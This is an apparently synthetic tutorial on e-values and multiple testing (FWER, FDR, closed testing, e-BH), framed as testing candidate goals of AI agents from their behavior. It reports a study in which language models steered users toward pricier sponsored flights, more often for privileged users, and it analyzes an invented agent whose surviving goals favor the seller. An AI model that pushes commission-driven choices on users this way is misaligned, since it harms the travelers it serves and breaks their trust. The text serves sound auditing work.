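# Controlling false rejections when many candidate goals are tested at once with e-values

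## How an e-value tests one candidate goal

An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from data, that measures the evidence against a hypothesis. Its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against it. Statisticians use e-values alongside the older and better-known p-value. Five researchers settled on the name in a video call in 2020 (Ramdas and Wang, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, 2025), but the most common e-value, the likelihood ratio, is about a century old.

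The hypotheses here concern the goals of trained AI systems. Training shapes a system's behavior but leaves no readable statement of its goals, so an investigator has to infer them from that behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that no established method does this reliably. *Position* (2026), a paper on the behavioral testing of AI agents, lists inferring implicit objectives from chains of actions among the field's open research needs, and adds that having people read such chains is slow, subjective and hard to scale. An e-value helps with part of this task by measuring how strongly a record of actions counts against a single candidate goal. An investigator with a list of candidates can then reject some of them, and the error to guard against is rejecting a goal that the system has.

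### From a goal to probabilities

Behavior can count against a goal only if the goal makes some actions more likely than others. An objective such as "book the cheapest flight" does not specify how often a system with that objective would book something else, and even capable systems make mistakes. Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate a small maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a target square. It succeeded in every run, but between 1 and 2 percent of its moves were suboptimal. A rule that rejected a goal after any suboptimal move would have rejected the correct one.

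A candidate goal therefore needs a rule for acting as well as an objective. The usual choice is the Boltzmann rule, which favors better actions and leaves some probability for worse ones:

p(a) = exp(β·v(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·v(b))

Here v(a) is the value of action a under the goal, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β sets how closely choice follows value. All actions are equally likely at β = 0, and the best one is nearly certain at a very large β. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a language model in a similar maze, turning the values of the neighboring squares into probabilities of moving left, right, up or down.

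Suppose a test scene offers a travel-booking agent two flights, and the one on the left is $110 cheaper. The candidate goal is the lowest fare, every $50 saved is worth one unit of value, and β = 1. The left flight is then worth 2.2 units more, and the rule gives it a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2.2)), or 0.90, of being chosen. With β = 2, the same goal gives 0.99. Because the probability depends on both the goal and the rule, the investigator tests them together.

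The rest of the argument assumes the rule is known, because the guarantees below would not hold if its predicted probabilities were wrong. Okcu and colleagues did not know their agent's values, so they fitted them to its actions. In situations the fitted model had not seen, it correctly predicted which of four moves the agent made 45 percent of the time. An investigator testing a candidate goal instead writes down the values before looking at the behavior.

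One could also use Bayes' theorem to infer the goal from the observed actions. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does this by multiplying each goal's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that goal. The result ranks the goals against each other, but it always divides all the probability among the goals on the list, even if the right one is missing. An e-value needs no prior over goals and tests each goal separately, so every goal on the list can be rejected.

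### The null hypothesis, the p-value and the e-value

Statisticians call the claim being tested the null hypothesis. For a goal g, it is the claim that the system's behavior follows p_g, the probabilities that g predicts. An investigator who rejects this claim rules out g, and makes a false rejection if the claim is true.

A p-value is a number that, if the null hypothesis is true, has probability at most u of being u or less, for any level u. It is usually the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the null hypothesis is true, an investigator who rejects it whenever the p-value is at most α has probability at most α of rejecting it.

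An e-value is a nonnegative number E whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The matching rule is to reject when E ≥ 1/α, which for α = 0.1 means an e-value of 10 or more. This rule also errs with probability at most α, by an argument known as Markov's inequality. Write 1{E ≥ 1/α} for the quantity that equals 1 if the investigator rejects and 0 if not, and 𝔼_g for the expected value when g's null hypothesis is true. Then:

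1{E ≥ 1/α} ≤ α·E, because α·E is at least 1 in the first case and at least 0 in the second.

P_g(E ≥ 1/α) = 𝔼_g[1{E ≥ 1/α}] ≤ α·𝔼_g[E] ≤ α.

The proof uses only the sign and expected value of E, so the rule is very general but also cautious. Ramdas and Wang compare p-values and e-values in a textbook test on normally distributed data. The p-value reaches 0.01 when the test statistic is 2.58 from zero, while an e-value for the same test reaches 100 only at 3.27. The reciprocal 1/E is always a valid p-value, but the reciprocal of a p-value is generally not an e-value, because its expected value can be infinite. Grünwald, Koolen and Ziegel, who edited a 2026 magazine issue on the subject, acknowledge that e-values sometimes need more data than a classical test with a sample size set in advance. In return, researchers are free to stop or continue collecting data and to combine results.

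### Building an e-value from a run of choices

The standard construction compares the goal's predictions with a rival set of probabilities, q. Before each scene the investigator writes down q for the actions on offer. After the choice she divides the probability that q gave to the chosen action by the probability that the goal gave to it, and multiplies the result into a running product:

M_n = [q_1(a_1)/p_g(a_1)] × [q_2(a_2)/p_g(a_2)] × … × [q_n(a_n)/p_g(a_n)]

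Each factor is a likelihood ratio. If the system follows p_g, the expected value of a factor is Σ p_g(a)·q(a)/p_g(a) = Σ q(a) = 1.

The lowest-fare goal gives the left flight probability 0.9 in every scene. If q gives each flight probability 0.5, a left choice multiplies the product by 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and a right choice multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the choices follow this goal, the expected factor is 0.9 × 0.556 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as required.

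Suppose the agent takes the right-hand flight in four scenes out of ten. The e-value is then 5⁴ × 0.556⁶, or about 18.4. That is above 10, so the investigator rules the goal out at level 0.1. Three right-hand flights would have given an e-value of 2.0, and five would have given 165.

If the agent did follow the goal, a typical run of ten choices would contain one right choice, giving an e-value of 0.025. The expected value is still 1 because rare runs with many right choices produce very large e-values. Under the goal, the probability of four or more right choices in ten is only 1.3 percent, well below the 10 percent that Markov's inequality allows.

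The investigator may revise q between scenes based on earlier choices, but she may not change it after seeing the choice in the current scene. If she did, and always gave probability 1 to whatever the agent had just done, each left choice would multiply the product by 1.11 and each right choice would multiply it by 10. The expected factor would be 2 under a true null hypothesis. One right choice in ten scenes would raise the product to 26. An agent that follows the goal makes at least one right choice in 65 percent of ten-scene runs, and the investigator would wrongly rule out its goal in each of those runs.

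A badly chosen q, fixed in advance, never raises the risk of a false rejection, but it reduces power, the ability to reject a false goal. If the agent takes the left flight 80 percent of the time, the lowest-fare goal is wrong because it gives that flight a probability of 90 percent. With q = 0.5, the product shrinks by about 14 percent per scene in a typical run, so the false goal looks better and better. With a q that gives the left flight 0.8, the product typically grows by about 4.5 percent per scene and needs about 52 scenes to reach 10.

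The product grows fastest when q equals the system's own action probabilities. Shafer (2019) derives this in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* from the fact that the product's long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of its factors. The investigator does not know the system's probabilities, but she can estimate them from past scenes. In Ramdas and Wang's simulation with normally distributed data, once the sample is large, a q re-estimated after each observation makes the product grow at the same rate as a q set to the true distribution from the start.

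### The e-value as money won

Shafer reads the same arithmetic as a bet. Someone asserts that the system has goal g and offers to sell any payoff at a price that is fair under g's probabilities. A skeptic pays $1 for a ticket worth $5 if the agent goes right and 56 cents if it goes left. She spends the whole payoff on the next scene's ticket. After the ten scenes above, she has turned $1 into $18.40. The e-value is the factor by which she multiplied her stake.

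If the goal is right, no strategy for buying such tickets is expected to make money. Michael Jordan, in the foreword to ERCIM News' *E-values* (2026), compares the null hypothesis to a casino whose odds are against the player, so that her wealth shrinks however she bets. She can still win a large amount by luck, but Markov's inequality limits how likely this is.

The betting picture also explains why e-values tend to be smaller than the reciprocals of p-values. In the ten-scene example, the p-value is 0.013 and its reciprocal is 78, while the e-value is 18.4. Ramdas and Wang describe the 78 as the winnings of someone who picked the best all-or-nothing bet after seeing the result, but the skeptic had to choose her bet before seeing it.

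### Watching while behavior comes in

An investigator who reads an agent's choices as they arrive will want to stop once the evidence suffices. But if she recomputes an ordinary p-value after every scene and stops the first time it falls to 0.1, her risk of a false rejection is above 0.1. In most standard tests, she is certain to reject a true null hypothesis if she keeps going long enough.

The running product M_1, M_2, … has no such weakness, because it is an e-process: a running e-value that the investigator may read at any stopping time and that is still an e-value there. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that relies only on what she knows so far. The product qualifies because each new factor has expected value 1 given everything before it. Ville's inequality then extends Markov's to the whole run:

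P_g(M_t ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α

The reason is that if the investigator stops the first time the product reaches 1/α, its value at that moment is an e-value, so Markov's inequality applies to it. In the ten-scene example, if three of the four right choices came within the first five scenes, the product was 38.6 after the fifth, and she could have stopped there and ruled the goal out.

Monitoring the evidence during a test can substantially reduce the data needed. Ramdas and Wang test whether a coin is fair against the alternative that it lands heads 60 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of each type of error. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses. A test that monitors the likelihood ratio, rejects fairness at 20 and stops without rejecting at 0.05 needs about 139 tosses on average if the alternative is true.

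The investigator also doesn't need to know why someone else stopped. In another example from Ramdas and Wang, a scientist receives a record of eight tosses: two heads, a tail, then five heads. The p-value for a fair coin is 0.035 if the plan was to toss eight times and 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row. The scientist can't tell from the record alone which plan was used, but the likelihood ratio with q = 0.8 for heads is 10.7 under either. An investigator who inherits another team's logs is often in this position. She still can't rely on the e-value if the team deleted the scenes it disliked.

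### Ten goals for a travel-booking agent

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models recommend flights. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the models favor airlines that paid the company a commission. For each request, a model could recommend a cheap flight or a much more expensive sponsored one. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Averaged over the models, the rate was 64 percent for users in privileged occupations and 49 percent for disadvantaged users. Several goals could explain these results. A model might be following the company's suggestion, pursuing commissions, or selling expensive tickets to people who can pay.

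The running example is an invented agent of this kind. An investigator records its choices over a long series of scenes and uses this one record to compute an e-value for each of ten candidate goals. Each goal has its own rule for acting, and each e-value has its own q.

| Goal | The agent books | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | the lowest fare | 180 |
| G2 | the lowest total price, with bags and seats | 64 |
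| G3 | the shortest journey | 40 |
| G4 | the fewest stops | 31 |
| G5 | the earliest arrival | 22 |
| G6 | the ticket that is easiest to cancel | 14 |
| G7 | the dearest flight the user seems able to afford | 6 |
| G8 | the flight with the highest commission | 2 |
| G9 | any flight of a sponsoring airline | 0.8 |
| G10 | the airline that the company's instructions favor | 0.3 |

Taken one at a time at α = 0.1, the tests rule out G1 to G6 and leave G7 to G10 standing.

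The investigator has failed to rule out four goals, but this doesn't show that the agent has one of them, or that G10, which has the lowest e-value, is the most likely. A low e-value may only mean that q was a poor bet, as with the agent that went left 80 percent of the time. The scenes may also fail to separate the candidates. If the company's instructions favor exactly the sponsoring airlines, and these all pay the same commission, then G8, G9 and G10 can predict the same choices in every scene. The true goal may also be missing from the list. As Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with quite different aims can behave as a given goal predicts when doing so serves those aims.

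The six rejections also need care. Each test alone has at most a 0.1 probability of a false rejection, but the probability of at least one among the ten depends on how many null hypotheses are true. If all ten goals predicted different probabilities for the same scenes, at most one null hypothesis could be true, and the probability of a false rejection would stay at most 0.1 however many goals were tested. But if G8, G9 and G10 make identical predictions and those predictions are right, three null hypotheses are true at once. Each e-value has its own q and so its own chance of being large by luck, and the probability of at least one false rejection can reach 0.3. If the investigator tested each goal on a separate set of scenes, all ten null hypotheses could be true. Ten independent tests, each with a 10 percent chance of a false rejection, would then produce at least one in 65 percent of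 investigations, and an average of one per investigation.

Shafer illustrates the problem with a scientist who bets a dollar on each of 20 attempts, loses the first 19 and wins $20 on the last. Her score is 1, the $20 she won divided by the $20 she risked. An investigator with ten candidate goals must therefore choose whether to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making any false rejection, or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false rejections among all her rejections.

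## Deciding which errors to control when many goals are tested

Suppose the investigator rules out G1 to G6, but the agent's goal was G5, the earliest arrival. One of her six rejections is then false. Statisticians call a rejection a "discovery", so here a discovery is a goal ruled out. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, where V is the number of false rejections and R is the number of all rejections. In this example it is 1/6, or about 0.17. If she rejects nothing, the FDP is 0 by convention.

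The investigator can't compute the FDP, because she doesn't know which null hypotheses are true. She can only choose a procedure that limits errors on average over the records the agent might have produced. In this notation, the family-wise error rate (FWER) and the false discovery rate (FDR) are:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

FDR = 𝔼[V/R]

The FDP is 0 when there are no false rejections and at most 1 otherwise, so the FDR never exceeds the FWER. If every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is false and the two rates are equal. They differ most when many null hypotheses are false, because each correct rejection increases R, so a false rejection raises the FDP by less.

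### How many null hypotheses can be true together

An agent has only one set of action probabilities in a given scene, so at most one null hypothesis is true if any two goals on the list predict different probabilities in at least one of the scenes used to test them both. Call the goal with the true null hypothesis g*. The investigator makes a false rejection only if she rejects g*, so when she rejects every goal with an e-value of at least 1/α,

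FWER = P(E_g* ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

The other e-values do not appear in this calculation, so she doesn't need a correction, even if the e-values depend on each other. If no null hypothesis on the list is true, she can't make a false rejection.

Statisticians call this argument the partitioning principle. They divide the possibilities into mutually exclusive cells, test each cell at the full level α, and reject a broader claim only after rejecting every cell inside it. Stefansson, Kim and Hsu introduced the principle in 1988, and Finner and Strassburger generalized it in 2002. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2017) applies it to rankings of institutions such as hospitals. Three hospitals can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, and exactly one of these orders is true.

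The principle also helps an investigator who isn't sure how closely an agent's choices follow its values. She can test the lowest-fare objective at β = 0.5, 1 and 2. These are three candidate goals with different predictions, so she can test each at level 0.1 without correction. But she can rule out the objective itself only if she rejects all three. If the e-values are 6, 180 and 2,000, the lowest fare stays on the list because she can't reject the β = 0.5 version, in which choices follow values most loosely.

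### The surviving goals as a confidence set

The goals that survive form a confidence set, which contains the agent's goal with probability at least 1 − α if that goal is on the list. In the running example, if the ten goals all predict different probabilities and one of them is right, G7 to G10 are a 90 percent confidence set. All four put the seller's interests ahead of the traveler's, so the investigator can conclude with the same confidence that the agent's goal favors the seller. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *Confidence and discoveries with e-values*, show that she can draw any number of such conclusions from one set, and all of them are correct whenever the set contains the true goal.

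If each e-value comes from an e-process, the set of candidates not yet rejected can shrink as new behavioral data arrive. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes the resulting sequence of sets, called a confidence sequence. With probability at least 1 − α, the true candidate stays in the set throughout the study.

All of this assumes that the list includes the agent's goal. Ramdas and Wang point out that every null hypothesis in a multiple test may be false. In that case the FWER and the FDR are both 0 whatever the investigator rejects, and any surviving goals are wrong ones that the evidence has not yet ruled out. Her one safeguard is to check whether any goals survive. If the true goal is on the list, it survives with probability at least 1 − α, so the set of survivors is nonempty with at least that probability, as *M-estimation with e-statistics* (2026) observes.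 If all ten e-values reach 10, she can therefore reject the whole list at level 0.1.

The chance that the list is incomplete also affects how she should interpret the size of the set. *Model selection confidence sets for time series models* (2026) treats a small set as strong support for a particular model and a large one as a sign of uncertainty. That reading is sound if the true model is among the candidates, but if it isn't, the set also shrinks and eventually becomes empty. A single surviving goal with an e-value of 8 might therefore be the right one or a wrong one that hasn't been rejected yet.

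Forecasters use a related tool, the model confidence set, which contains the best of the available models with a chosen probability. Hansen and colleagues proposed it in 2011. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, rebuilt it with e-processes so that a forecaster can check it after every new observation. In one simulation they compared 49 forecasters, one of them ideal, at α = 0.1. After 1,000 observations the set had shrunk to 8.4 forecasters on average, and it kept the ideal one in all 1,000 runs. A sequential version of the original method gave smaller sets, but kept the ideal forecaster only about 80 percent of the time instead of the intended 90.

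Arnold and colleagues corrected for multiple testing in that simulation, but note that a forecaster can omit the correction if only one model is best. The same argument applies when only one goal is true. But a model confidence set compares candidates with each other, and under the usual definition some model is always best, however poor they all are. The test of a goal compares the goal's predictions with the agent's behavior, so testing can reject every goal on the list.

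### When several null hypotheses are true

Some goals may predict the same actions in every scene used, as G8, G9 and G10 might. Their three null hypotheses are then the same claim. *On inferential equivalence classes of causal models* (2026) has a similar result for causal models. A confidence set is as likely to keep a model that the data cannot distinguish from the true one as it is to keep the true one. If the three goals' shared predictions are right, each goal is therefore well protected from false rejection, but the three together are not, which is why the FWER can reach 0.3.

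*Throwing Vines at the Wall* (2025) makes the same distinction for model confidence sets. The guarantee may be that the set contains each best model with high probability, or that it contains all of them at once with high probability, which is stronger and may require a much larger set. When goals make identical predictions, the investigator can give their shared claim a single e-value, such as the average of the three, (2 + 0.8 + 0.3)/3 = 1.03, and keep or reject the three goals together. At most one claim on her list is then true, and the FWER is again at most 0.1. To tell the three goals apart, she needs new scenes, such as one where a sponsoring airline pays no commission.

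False rejections are harder to control for partial goals, which make predictions for only some of the scenes, because several can be true at once. For example, an agent may well book the shortest journey on business trips and the lowest fare on holidays. A list of ten such goals could contain ten true null hypotheses.

The number of true null hypotheses also grows when an investigator tests one list on several systems. Suppose a company saves five checkpoints, or intermediate versions, of the travel agent during training, and she tests all ten goals on each. If the goals exclude each other, at most five of the 50 null hypotheses are true, one per checkpoint. Rejecting at an e-value of 10 could give an FWER of 0.5. Rejecting at 50 brings it back to at most 0.1, because the e-value for each true hypothesis has at most a 0.02 chance of reaching 50. In general, if at most m null hypotheses can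 be true together, a threshold of m/α keeps the FWER at or below α.

In *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, Goeman and Solari (2010) credit Shaffer (1986) with this use of logical relations between hypotheses. Their standard example compares the averages of several groups. If groups A and B have different averages, C can't have the same average as both, so a statistician who has rejected "A equals B" no longer needs to guard against all the other equalities being true at once.

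### Choosing between the two error rates

Controlling the FDR gives poor protection to a single true goal. Suppose a system has exactly one of 40 mutually exclusive goals. An investigator who ignores the data and rejects all 40 makes exactly one false rejection, so her FDP is always 1/40. Her FDR is therefore 0.025, well within a limit of 0.1, even though she is certain to reject the system's goal and her FWER is 1.

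The main FDR procedure for e-values, e-BH, never rejects a goal whose e-value is below 1/α, so it protects a single true goal better than an FDR limit alone would require. But an investigator can still lower her FDP by adding goals that are easy to reject. She could add 30 absurd ones, such as booking only flights with prime numbers, and reject them all. If she also wrongly rejected the agent's real goal, her FDP would be small, but the traveler or regulator who relies on her result would be no better off.

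Controlling the FDR makes most sense when many null hypotheses may be true and mistakes are easy to correct. A laboratory that tests ten goals on each of 50 models has 500 null hypotheses, of which up to 50 may be true. To keep the FWER at 0.1 with a common threshold, it would need an e-value of 500 for each rejection. If it is only deciding which goals to set aside while it designs the next round of scenes, it may prefer to reject more goals and accept that about a tenth of the rejections are wrong. This is reasonable as long as someone tests the rejected goals again before relying on the models not having them.

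For a final decision about one system, the FWER is the better choice. If the investigator rejects G8, the highest commission, and the agent does pursue commissions, nobody may ever look for that goal again. Nine correct rejections of other goals don't make up for that mistake. Hartog and Lei (2025), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, give a similar example: in clinical trials with several doses or outcomes, one false positive can bring an ineffective treatment into use. The choice also changes what the surviving goals mean. Arnold and colleagues warn that a model confidence set built on the FDR would limit the fraction of excluded models that were wrongly excluded, but would no longer be guaranteed to contain the best models.

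### Controlling the family-wise error rate with e-values

An investigator who can't rule out any combination of true null hypotheses needs a correction. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which rejects the null hypothesis for each goal whose e-value is at least K/α, where K is the number of goals tested. Each true null hypothesis then has at most an α/K chance of being rejected, and there are at most K of them, so the chance of any false rejection is at most α. With ten goals and α = 0.1, the threshold is 100. Only G1, with an e-value of 180, reaches it.

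Closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel proposed in 1976, wastes less of the evidence. The true null hypotheses form some subset N of the list. If the investigator knew N, she could test it with the mean of its e-values. That mean is itself an e-value, because expected values add up even when the e-values are dependent. Ramdas and Wang prove that, without assumptions about dependence, no other method that treats all the e-values alike can combine them into a larger e-value, except where the result is at most 1 and so carries no evidence.

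She doesn't know N, so she rejects a goal only if every subset containing it has a mean e-value of at least 1/α. N is one of those subsets for any goal in N, so she can wrongly reject such a goal only if N's mean is at least 1/α. By Markov's inequality, that happens with probability at most α.

With ten goals, each goal belongs to 512 subsets, but Hartog and Lei found a shortcut. A subset has a mean of at least 10 if the amounts by which some of its e-values exceed 10 cover the amounts by which others fall short. The hardest subset for a goal to pass therefore contains all the goals with e-values below 10. The rule becomes: reject goal i if

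e_i ≥ 1/α + C, where C = Σ_j max(1/α − e_j, 0).

In the running example, the shortfalls of G7 to G10 are 4, 8, 9.2 and 9.7. They add up to C = 30.9, so the threshold is 40.9. G1 and G2 pass, with e-values of 180 and 64. G3 just misses, with an e-value of 40, because the mean of its e-value and those of G7 to G10 is (40 + 6 + 2 + 0.8 + 0.3)/5 = 9.82, which is below 10.

A goal's adjusted e-value is the smallest mean e-value among the subsets that contain the goal. The investigator rejects the goal if its adjusted e-value is at least 10.

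| Goal | E-value | Adjusted e-value | No correction | Closed testing | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 180 | 32.0 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| G2 | 64 | 14.5 | rejected | rejected | kept |
| G3 | 40 | 9.8 | rejected | kept | kept |
| G4 | 31 | 8.0 | rejected | kept | kept |
| G5 | 22 | 6.2 | rejected | kept | kept |
| G6 | 14 | 4.3 | rejected | kept | kept |
| G7 to G10 | 6 to 0.3 | 2.3 or less | kept | kept | kept |

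Holm's method, a common refinement of Bonferroni's, makes no additional rejections here. It lowers the threshold from 100 to 90 after the first rejection, but G2's e-value is only 64. Hartog and Lei prove that closed testing with means always rejects at least as many hypotheses as Holm's method does when it treats 1/E as a p-value. The advantage is largest when the false null hypotheses all have strong evidence against them. The threshold for closed testing is then at most (K₀ + 1)/α, where K₀ is the number of true null hypotheses, while Holm's method requires an e-value of at least K/α for its first rejection.

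Closed testing rejects four fewer goals than the uncorrected rule because it allows for every combination of true goals. An investigator who knows that some combinations are impossible need not lose all four. *Principles in harmony* (Brannath and Kluge, 2026) shows that closed testing and the partitioning principle follow the same steps, and in both a statistician may count an impossible combination as already rejected. If all ten goals exclude each other, only single goals are left to check, so the rule becomes E ≥ 10 and the investigator rejects six. She also rejects six if G8, G9 and G10 make identical predictions and the other goals exclude each other, because none of G1 to G6 can then be true together with another goal. It is therefore worth working out which goals can be true together before applying a correction.

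Closed testing can also reject a combination without rejecting any goal in it. Hartog and Lei give the example of three e-values, 25, 25 and 10, at α = 0.05, where the threshold is 20. Their mean is exactly 20, so the investigator may conclude that at least one null hypothesis is false. But the mean of 25 and 10 is 17.5, so she can't say which.

### Choosing the level late and watching the evidence

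G3's adjusted e-value of 9.82 would be enough at a level of 1/9.82, or 0.102. Having seen this, the investigator may be tempted to report her results at that level instead of 0.1. With ordinary p-values, choosing the level after seeing the data invalidates the guarantee. Hartog and Lei prove that closed testing with e-values keeps one of a different kind. Write α̂ for a level that she chooses from the data. Then

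𝔼[1{at least one false rejection at level α̂}/α̂] ≤ 1.

One can think of this as a fine of 1/α̂ for making any false rejection, which is 10 at level 0.1 and 100 at level 0.01. Her expected fine is at most 1 however she chooses the level. This holds because she is fined only if a true null hypothesis has an adjusted e-value of at least 1/α̂, so the fine is never more than the largest adjusted e-value among the true null hypotheses. That largest value is never more than the mean of the e-values in N, whose expected value is at most 1.

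If the level is fixed in advance, this is the usual FWER guarantee. If she chooses it afterward, the guarantee is weaker. It limits only the average fine over all investigations, whatever levels they report, so those reporting a level of 0.102 may make false rejections more than 10.2 percent of the time. Holm's method with p-values lacks even this weaker guarantee. Hartog and Lei show that with n₀ true null hypotheses and independent p-values, an investigator who picks the smallest level at which the method rejects anything has an expected fine of at least 1 + 1/n₀.

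The same approach works while behavior is still coming in, provided each subset's e-value is an e-process with respect to everything the investigator knows. She may stop at any stopping time and choose a level then, and the limit on her expected fine still holds. If she fixes the level α in advance, she has the stronger guarantee that the probability of any true null hypothesis's adjusted e-value ever reaching 1/α is at most α. So if G2's adjusted e-value reaches 14.5 on Tuesday and falls to 7 by Friday, she may still rule G2 out.

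She can't freely combine the two liberties by looking back at each goal's highest e-value and then choosing a level to suit it. Hartog and Lei give a counterexample with two e-processes that start at 1. At each step, one of three things happens with equal probability: both halve, the first doubles and the second halves, or the reverse. After one step, each e-process has an expected value of 1, but its highest value so far has an expected value of 4/3. An investigator who chose her level from these highest values would exceed the limit on her expected fine.

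To use the peaks in this way, she has to shrink them first. One valid formula replaces a peak x with √x − 1, so a peak of 100 counts as 9, and she needs a peak of 121 to reach 10. If she expects to rely on past peaks, fixing α in advance lets her reject with much smaller ones.

### Bounding the number of false rejections

The investigator may be willing to accept a few false rejections if she knows how many there could be, and closed testing can also bound that number. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) recounts that Goeman and Solari derived a bound in 2011 that holds simultaneously for every set of hypotheses a researcher might choose. To compute it, she finds the largest subset of her chosen hypotheses that closed testing did not reject as a combination. The size of that subset is the upper bound on her false rejections.

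Vovk and Wang carry out this calculation with means of e-values. Suppose the investigator wants to rule out G1 to G6, as the uncorrected rule does, but any combination of the ten null hypotheses may be true. To test whether three of her six rejections could be false, she takes the three with the smallest e-values, G4, G5 and G6 (31, 22 and 14). She then adds G7 to G10, whose e-values total 9.1, to make the mean as low as possible. The result is (31 + 22 + 14 + 9.1)/7 = 10.9, which is above 10, so she can reject the possibility of three false rejections. The smallest means for four, five and six false rejections are higher, so she can reject those too. For two false rejections, the smallest mean is (22 + 14 + 9.1)/6 = 7.5, which she can't reject. She can therefore say with 90 percent confidence that at most two of her six rejections are false.

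The same calculation gives at most one false rejection among G1 to G5, and none among G1 and G2. All these bounds hold simultaneously with 90 percent confidence, so she can compare them before deciding which goals to rule out. She might reject G1 to G5, accepting that one of those rejections may be false and that she won't know which one, if any, it is. These bounds apply to the specific rejections she makes, whereas an FDR guarantee applies only to the average over many investigations.

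Vovk and Wang illustrate such bounds with 200 simulated hypotheses, half of them false. A researcher who can run only 50 follow-up studies takes the 50 hypotheses with the largest e-values. At a threshold of 10, she can conclude that at least 40 of these null hypotheses are false, but at the stricter threshold of 100, only that at least 11 are. If she would rather limit the share of false rejections to 10 percent, then at a threshold of 10 she can reject 31 hypotheses, of which at most three are true.

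## Testing a fixed list of goals with the e-BH procedure

An investigator who decides to control the false discovery rate needs a rule that turns her e-values into a set of rejections. The main one is the e-BH procedure. Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted it from the BH procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling False Discovery Rate*, introduced for p-values. For a list of K candidate goals, fixed before she sees the behavior, e-BH has three steps:

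1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(αk).
3. Reject the k goals with the largest e-values, or none if no k qualifies.

With ten goals and α = 0.1, the threshold for the k-th largest e-value is 100/k.

| k | Goal | E-value | Threshold 100/k | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G1 | 180 | 100 | yes |
| 2 | G2 | 64 | 50 | yes |
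| 3 | G3 | 40 | 33.3 | yes |
| 4 | G4 | 31 | 25 | yes |
| 5 | G5 | 22 | 20 | yes |
| 6 | G6 | 14 | 16.7 | no |
| 7 | G7 | 6 | 14.3 | no |
| 8 | G8 | 2 | 12.5 | no |
| 9 | G9 | 0.8 | 11.1 | no |
| 10 | G10 | 0.3 | 10 | no |

The largest k that qualifies is 5, so the investigator rejects G1 to G5, and the cutoff for rejection is 20. Closed testing rejected two goals, and Bonferroni's method rejected one. Only the largest qualifying k matters, so a goal higher in the table can miss its threshold without changing the result. If G1 had an e-value of 90, it would miss the threshold of 100, but she would still reject all five.

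The thresholds come from a rough estimate of the false discovery proportion. By Markov's inequality, a true null hypothesis has at most a 1/t chance of producing an e-value of t or more, so with ten goals she should expect at most 10/t false rejections at a cutoff of t. At t = 20, that bound is 0.5, and dividing it by the five rejections gives an estimated proportion of 10 percent. Lowering the cutoff to 14 would add G6 as a sixth rejection, but the bound would rise to 0.71 and the estimated proportion to 12 percent.

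### Why the false discovery rate stays below α

This estimate treats the cutoff as fixed, but e-BH chooses it from the data, so the proof has to allow for that. Wang (2022) gives such a proof in a few lines in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*. As before, N is the set of goals whose null hypotheses are true, K₀ is the size of N, and R is the number of rejections.

1. Each false rejection adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, so FDP = Σ 1{g rejected}/R, where the sum runs over the goals g in N.
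2. If e-BH rejects g, then E_g ≥ K/(αR), which rearranges to 1/R ≤ αE_g/K.
3. Therefore 1{g rejected}/R ≤ αE_g/K. If e-BH keeps g, the left side is 0 and the inequality still holds.
4. Adding up over N gives FDP ≤ (α/K) Σ E_g.
5. Taking expected values gives FDR ≤ (α/K) Σ 𝔼[E_g] ≤ αK₀/K.

Line 3 removes the need to account for dependence between the e-values. Its left side contains R, which depends on all ten e-values, but its right side contains only the e-value of g. The rest of the proof only adds expected values, which is valid under any dependence, so she can test all ten goals on one record of behavior.

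If all ten null hypotheses are true, the bound is 0.1. If G8, G9 and G10 share the correct predictions and the other goals are wrong, it is 0.03. Wang and Ramdas show that the FDR can equal the bound for an unlucky combination of e-values. Suppose the e-values of these three goals are all 33.3 with probability 0.03 and all 0 otherwise, while every other goal has an e-value of 0. Each of the three e-values then has an expected value of 1. When they are 33.3, e-BH rejects all three hypotheses and no others, so the FDR is 0.03.

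No procedure that applies one increasing transformation to all the e-values can reject more than e-BH and still control the FDR for every possible set of e-values. Boosting and closed e-BH can reject more because they fall outside this class. Boosting uses knowledge of how each e-value is distributed, and closed e-BH looks at subsets of goals.

### What BH needs when it uses p-values

BH sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/K, and rejects the k goals with the smallest p-values. Applying BH to the reciprocals 1/E gives exactly the e-BH rejections. The proof above does not work for p-values in general, because its second line would become 1/R ≤ α/(K·P_g), and 1/P_g is generally not an e-value.

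If the p-values are independent, Wang avoids this problem by defining R_g as the number of goals BH would reject if the p-value of g were 0. R_g depends only on the other goals' p-values, and it equals R whenever BH rejects g. Given R_g = r, BH rejects g with probability at most αr/K. Each such rejection adds 1/r to the FDP, so g adds at most α/K to the FDR whatever r is. With K₀ such goals, the FDR is again at most αK₀/K.

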